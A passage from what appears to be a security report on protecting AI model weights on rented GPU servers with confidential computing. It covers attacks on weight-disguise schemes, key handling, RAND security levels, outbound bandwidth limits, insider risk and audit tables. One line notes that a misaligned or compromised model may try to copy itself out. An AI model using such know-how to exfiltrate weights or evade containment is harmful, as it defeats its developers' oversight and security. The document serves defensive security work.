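The measurements support this. The 8-billion-parameter model took 187 seconds to begin answering a 128-token prompt with a fresh mask each time, compared with 3.61 seconds with reused vectors. Using more secret vectors lengthened the attack only in proportion to their number, and choosing a random subset for each mask didn't stop it.

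Reusing vectors also defeats schemes that mix hidden test inputs with real ones to catch a GPU that returns false results. If the TEE builds these tests from a fixed set of vectors, the attacker can recognise them, answer them correctly and falsify the other results.

Other disguises have failed for different reasons. *Game of Arrows* (2025) finds that existing lightweight schemes share a weakness because the disguised weights point in a similar direction to the originals. For example, if the TEE multiplies a row of weights (2, 4) by a secret 3, the result, (6, 12), points in the same direction. If the developer adapted its model from a public one, an attacker may be able to match the disguised rows to the public ones.

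The example developer doesn't need partial shielding, because its GPUs are confidential. A developer whose customer has only ordinary GPUs should not treat partial shielding as equivalent to confidential GPUs.

### What careful key handling can do

Giving each of the eight GPUs' shards its own key seems an obvious improvement. There is a technical reason to divide the file anyway. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights are large enough to exceed the amount of data a cipher can safely encrypt under one key. AES-GCM, for example, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes as a single message, so a terabyte needs at least fifteen messages.

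Separate keys give little protection against theft if one virtual machine receives them all, as on the example server. The attacker must extract 256 bytes instead of 32, which takes about four minutes at one byte per second. Separate keys help more if different machines hold them, as when a model is spread over several servers, or if each accelerator decrypts its own shard. A break-in at one machine would then expose only part of the model.

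Short-lived keys work better against a thief who is collecting encrypted files. The developer can encrypt a new copy of the weights each time the server starts and destroy the previous key. A file stolen last month is then useless, and a host that restarts the server can't add to what it learned about the old key. Each upload takes minutes, which is acceptable for a server that runs for weeks.

The developer has to change the key that encrypts the weights themselves. Many key services replace only the master key on a schedule, which doesn't stop a thief who already has the weights' key.

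The developer could also keep the encrypted file in its own storage and send it to the approved program over an encrypted connection. The host would record a terabyte of traffic encrypted with a temporary key that both ends soon erase. Someone who later stole the key to the weights would have no file to decrypt.

A hardware security module can protect the master key well because it decrypts data on request but never releases the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that an attacker then needs permission to use the key, rather than the key itself. But these modules are built to decrypt small items, so the server still has to receive the key that decrypts the weights, and that key's safety then depends on the TEE.

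A forged attestation report defeats all of these measures, because the broker would send fresh keys, every shard and the file itself to the machine that presented it. The measures also don't protect the weights once they are in GPU memory in readable form. A developer that suspects a theft can change every key and encrypt every file again, but a thief who already has a readable copy can still use it.

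## Deciding whether a deployment is good enough

A developer deciding whether to put its model weights on a rented server usually starts with *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The report defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

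| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls, encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No machines shared with other organisations, two-person approval of sensitive changes |
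| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, a separate room |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or tamper-proof devices that never release the weights |

RAND offers the levels as benchmarks, not as a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024.

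The approver should therefore choose the required security level before looking at the server. If theft would mainly cost the developer money, SL3 may be enough. A model that could help someone cause mass harm needs SL4 or higher.

### What RAND asks of a TEE

Confidential computing first appears at SL4. The experts overwhelmingly supported it as the next step for protecting weights, although RAND described it in mid-2024 as not yet ready for production. RAND sets three conditions, and the example deployment meets only one of them:

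1. **The TEE must protect against physical attacks.** The example fails, because Intel and AMD exclude attacks on the memory bus and NVIDIA makes no promise about someone who opens the GPU package. The developer can't fix this.
2. **The key that encrypts the weights must originate in the TEE and stay there.** The example fails, because the developer creates the key on its own machines. To meet the condition, it would have to move the key broker into a TEE and encrypt the weights there too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either training and finishing the model inside a TEE, or using hardened servers and destroying the readable copy once an encrypted one exists.
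3. **The TEE must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's responses.** The example can meet this with a small serving program and a strict list of approved measurements.

SL4 also requires four independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. An auditor should count memory encryption, page ownership checks, attestation and encrypted GPU links as one layer, because a forged attestation report defeats all of them at once by causing the key to be sent to another machine.

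### Later standards

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends its framework to research know-how, which is harder to isolate than a file of weights, and proposes five separate levels for it. The *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, gives broader advice for AI systems of any type. The guide's page *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. The interposer attacks of 2025 and 2026 contradict that claim, so an approver shouldn't accept it as evidence.

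The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from AI companies, has drafted a standard for the highest level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It assumes an attacker equivalent to a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The weights are kept in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that are unrelated to SGX enclaves. Each weight enclave must be in a single facility, and the surrounding network has no outside connections, so a rented server that answers requests over the internet can't meet this draft.

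Thiergart and colleagues also find current GPUs inadequate. NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on the server processor's TEE to isolate memory and check code, whereas the draft requires an accelerator that can deny the host access on its own. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Because such hardware takes years to develop, the task force urges the companies to press chip makers for it now.

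### Legal requirements and company promises

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to help them comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance in other ways. These requirements took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

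ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers theft and insider threats and requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for models and their physical infrastructure throughout the models' life. The code itself adds that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

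It is unclear whether "adequate" protection requires a developer to defend against an interposer. A developer would struggle to justify leaving a published firmware flaw unpatched, but could reasonably argue that no supplier sells a server processor that resists interposers. The approver should record which attackers the deployment is meant to stop and why the risk from any others is acceptable.

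AI companies also make their own commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023 that tie a model's capabilities to safety requirements, including security. In 2024, RAND found that such frameworks did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. The approver should check which attackers the developer promises to stop for this model in its current framework, and then ask which measures support that promise.

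### What companies have deployed

Existing systems show that confidential inference works, but most public guarantees concern users' data:

| System | What it protects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Users' requests | In production |
| Google's confidential virtual machines and GPU nodes | Whatever the customer puts in them | Commercial building blocks |
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Prompts and fine-tuning data, as described at the preview | Previewed |
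| Microsoft's Azure AI Confidential Inferencing | Users' data; Red Hat also links it to protecting weights | On offer in 2025, according to Red Hat |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | Users' data, weights or both | Design principles from 2025 |
| NVIDIA's reference architecture | Users' data and weights | Blueprint from 2026 |
| Red Hat and Tinfoil's project | Users' data and weights | Exploratory work from 2025 |

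Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a design close to the example. The developer packs the weights into a container image, the usual format for distributing cloud software, encrypts it, and releases the key after attestation. Users check the same machine before sending data. Red Hat says the work is not part of a supported product. It also claims that decryption inside the TEE "guarantees" that the host never sees the model, which is too strong a claim given past attacks on TEEs.

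Apple's system is the strongest precedent for checking software in public, because outsiders can inspect every production build. It doesn't show whether the example developer can safely give its weights to a server that someone else operates. Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud is closer to that situation, since it puts a closed model near the customer's data, but the public description of that preview is about protecting the customer's secrets. None of these accounts documents a developer relying on a TEE alone to protect its most capable model from the server's operator.

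### Limiting outgoing traffic

Weights are much larger than a model's answers, so a slow outgoing connection can prevent bulk theft. For SL4, RAND suggests using hardware, such as cables with limited bandwidth, to keep a protected site's total yearly output below about 5 percent of the size of the weights. For the example model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or 1.6 kilobytes per second.

A busy server needs more than this. One that generates 5,000 tokens per second for all its users, at about 4 bytes of text per token, sends 20 kilobytes per second. The table shows how long a theft would take if the thief could use the whole connection. It includes two smaller targets because RAND warns that a copy with only 4 bits per weight can still perform well, and recommends assuming that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than its file.

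| Outgoing limit | Full 1 TB | 4-bit copy, 500 GB | RAND's cautious estimate, 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 20 kilobytes per second | 19 months | 9.5 months | 58 days |
| 1.6 kilobytes per second | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |

The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly over these limits. Some thought them very effective and compatible with normal use, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both sides are partly right about the example server. RAND's suggested limit would block more than nine-tenths of its answers, but a limit just above normal traffic would lengthen a theft from minutes to months, giving the developer time to notice.

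Thiergart and colleagues recommend reducing the data that has to leave the system, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answer. They also warn that a misaligned or compromised model may try to copy itself out. A hardware limit on outbound data would slow such a model as much as it would slow a human thief.

The limit fails if an encrypted copy of the weights is already outside it, because a thief then needs to send out only the key. The developer should therefore keep the encrypted file out of the operator's ordinary storage. The limit also doesn't stop an operator who controls the cables.

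### People, monitoring and patches

An attacker may find it easier to bribe an employee than to break a processor. RAND estimates that a capable criminal group has a 60 to 80 percent chance of succeeding with bribery against an average technology company with only basic security. In the example, an employee who can add a measurement to the key broker's list can send the key to a malicious program without attacking the hardware.

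SL3 requires at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, with no way for anyone to bypass that approval. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours so that colleagues can see a change and block it. The example developer should apply both rules to the broker's code, its list of measurements and its minimum firmware versions. SL4 also requires further approval before one person, or two people acting together, can physically reach the hardware.

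The developer also needs logs that an intruder can't rewrite. RAND suggests sending them over a one-way link to a separate network. It also recommends having test software inside the protected site constantly try to send data out. The example developer could run this test on an identical server loaded with random numbers instead of weights.

RAND's SL3 benchmark requires production systems to install critical security updates, including firmware and microcode, within seven days or lose access. A running server already has the weights, so the developer has to shut it down if it misses the deadline.

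A seven-day deadline may be unrealistic for firmware updates, which server makers often take months to adapt. The developer could count the seven days from when the operator receives a usable update, but the server remains vulnerable until then. The contract should therefore allow the developer to leave without penalty when a serious flaw has no fix.

### The cost of giving up shared hosts

A shared server doesn't meet SL3, because RAND rules out machines that other organisations also use. A dedicated server removes the co-tenants but doesn't restrict the operator.

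For the example developer, the extra cost is small because the model already fills all eight GPUs. A developer whose model fits on one GPU would still pay for all eight, so it could pay up to eight times as much unless it had enough traffic to run more copies on the other GPUs. Such a developer might reasonably accept a shared server for a model that would be cheap to replace and would do little harm if stolen.

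Leaving the public cloud costs much more. The developer has to buy servers before it knows how much traffic it will have, and it can't return them when demand falls. It also needs its own security staff. For SL3, RAND suggests at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the organisation, whichever is larger, and for SL4 it suggests about a hundred people. A large AI company can spread that cost over many servers, but a small one may end up with a private facility that is less secure than a good cloud.

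### Attackers with AI assistance

Security assessments often assume that few people have the skills for a hardware attack. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to give attackers with fewer resources more of these skills. This is a forecast, but researchers have already used AI in parts of their attacks. The TDXRay team used a language model to clean up its traces, and the HyperTheft team trained a neural network to interpret patterns in ciphertext.

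In both cases, people found the leak and AI interpreted the data, so neither shows an AI system finding a new flaw in a processor. But an attacker could use AI to adapt a published software attack to a different kernel or server, since adapting an attack takes less skill than inventing one. AI can also explain how to fit an interposer, but someone still has to enter the building to install it.

The approver should give little weight to the argument that a software attack is too difficult for most people. Approval should expire, perhaps after six months, or sooner if researchers publish a new attack on the server's hardware.

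### Before the audit

An auditor should first ask for a list of every copy of the weights. In the talk *Security*, a co-author of the SL5 draft says that AI companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. If such a copy exists, a thief has no reason to attack the server.

The auditor should then test the key broker, because a policy document only shows what the broker should do. The test should send requests that the broker ought to refuse: a report with debug mode on, one with old firmware, a used nonce, a retired program, and a GPU in developer mode. If the broker releases a test key for any of these requests, the approver should refuse the deployment wherever the server is.

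### The example on a shared server

In this version, the developer rents all eight GPUs, but the operator rents the spare processor cores to other customers.

| Attacker | What holds | What fails | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-tenant | It can't directly read the virtual machine's memory or use its GPUs | A flaw in the hypervisor could give it the host's powers; shared caches can leak information | Hypervisor patch dates; proof that customers never share a core; microcode version in the attestation report |
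| Hostile host | Page checks, encryption and attestation, on a fully patched machine | Page traces and cache timing; forged reports where a fix is missing | A fresh attestation report from this server; the exact firmware package; the broker's test results |
| Visitor | An interposer can't reach GPU memory | An interposer on main memory, with help from the host's software, can lead to the key or the weights | Door records, two-person maintenance, photographs of the memory slots |
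| Laboratory attacker | A list of approved chips blocks reports signed by other chips | A stolen key from a listed chip; hardware altered before delivery | Chip identities recorded at installation; delivery records |

The approver should refuse this version. It falls short of SL3 however well the TEE works, and for this model the developer can remove the co-tenants at little cost.

### The example on a dedicated server in a public cloud

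Here the operator rents no part of the machine to anyone else. Attestation describes the developer's own virtual machine and doesn't reveal whether other virtual machines are running, so the developer depends on the contract and the operator's records. Renting bare metal gives better assurance because the developer runs its own hypervisor.

| Attacker | What holds | What fails | Evidence to demand |
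|---|---|---|---|
| Co-tenant | No other customer runs code on the server | The operator could place someone there by mistake; customers elsewhere may still attack the management systems | A contract for the whole server; placement records; an audit of the management network |
| Hostile host | The TEE's protections, on a fully patched machine | The operator still controls the boot firmware and can exploit any flaw that depends on it | Attestation results; firmware history; an independent review of staff access |
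| Visitor | Locks, guards and two-person rules, if the operator is honest | A dishonest operator can let the visitor in and alter the records | An outside witness for maintenance; inspection after every unplanned outage |
| Laboratory attacker | A list of approved chips, if someone independent compiled it | The operator chose and received the hardware, and could have altered it | Purchase and delivery records; independent inspection before first use |

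Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders have difficulty verifying an operator's limits on staff access, and that AWS had a third party review its Nitro design. The auditor should ask any other provider for a similar review. The review should also cover the management interfaces, because an administrator who can't log in to a virtual machine may still be able to copy or reconfigure it.

The approver could accept this version at SL3 for a model whose theft would mainly cause commercial loss. The operator must have earned the approver's trust in its physical security, and the contract must include the access rules and patch deadlines. RAND also expects an SL3 deployment to use a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, so the provider's standard service may not qualify.

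The approver should refuse to deploy a dangerous model in the shared cloud. SL4 requires at least a separate room for the developer's hardware. RAND doubts that standard cloud services can provide the necessary isolation, though a specially arranged service might.

### The example in a facility the developer controls

The developer now owns the server and controls who can enter the room that houses it. An attack from the host would therefore come from one of the developer's own administrators or from an intruder using an administrator's account.

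| Attacker | What holds | What fails | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-tenant | No outside customers are on the server | The developer's own less secure programs could take their place | An inventory showing that the server has no other use |
| Hostile host | The TEE keeps administrators away from the weights; a hardware limit slows copying | An administrator who also controls the broker can approve malicious code | Separate staff for the servers and the broker; two-person approval records; a failed test theft |
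| Visitor | The developer can supervise everyone and inspect the hardware | Bribed staff or contractors can still fit an interposer | An attempted break-in by an outside team; regular slot inspections |
| Laboratory attacker | The developer can choose its suppliers and examine deliveries | A hidden change inside a chip may pass inspection | X-ray and electrical tests of samples; unbroken custody from factory to rack |

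The TEE is still worth using here because it limits what one corrupt administrator can do. It no longer has to defend against the building's owner, which current hardware does badly. The developer can install the traffic limit itself and keep the encrypted file behind it.

Of the three versions, an approver could consider only this one for a dangerous model, and ownership alone doesn't bring it to SL4. The hardware still doesn't meet RAND's condition on physical attacks, so guards, inspections and supervised maintenance have to compensate. If the developer can't staff these controls day and night, a well-run cloud may protect the weights better.

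A customer's own site, such as the hospital's server room, reverses these advantages, because the customer controls the host and the hardware and decides who can enter. For such sites, RAND envisions tamper-proof devices that store and run a model without ever releasing its weights, but in 2024 it knew of none that had been built. Until someone builds one, a developer should ship to these sites only models whose theft it could tolerate.
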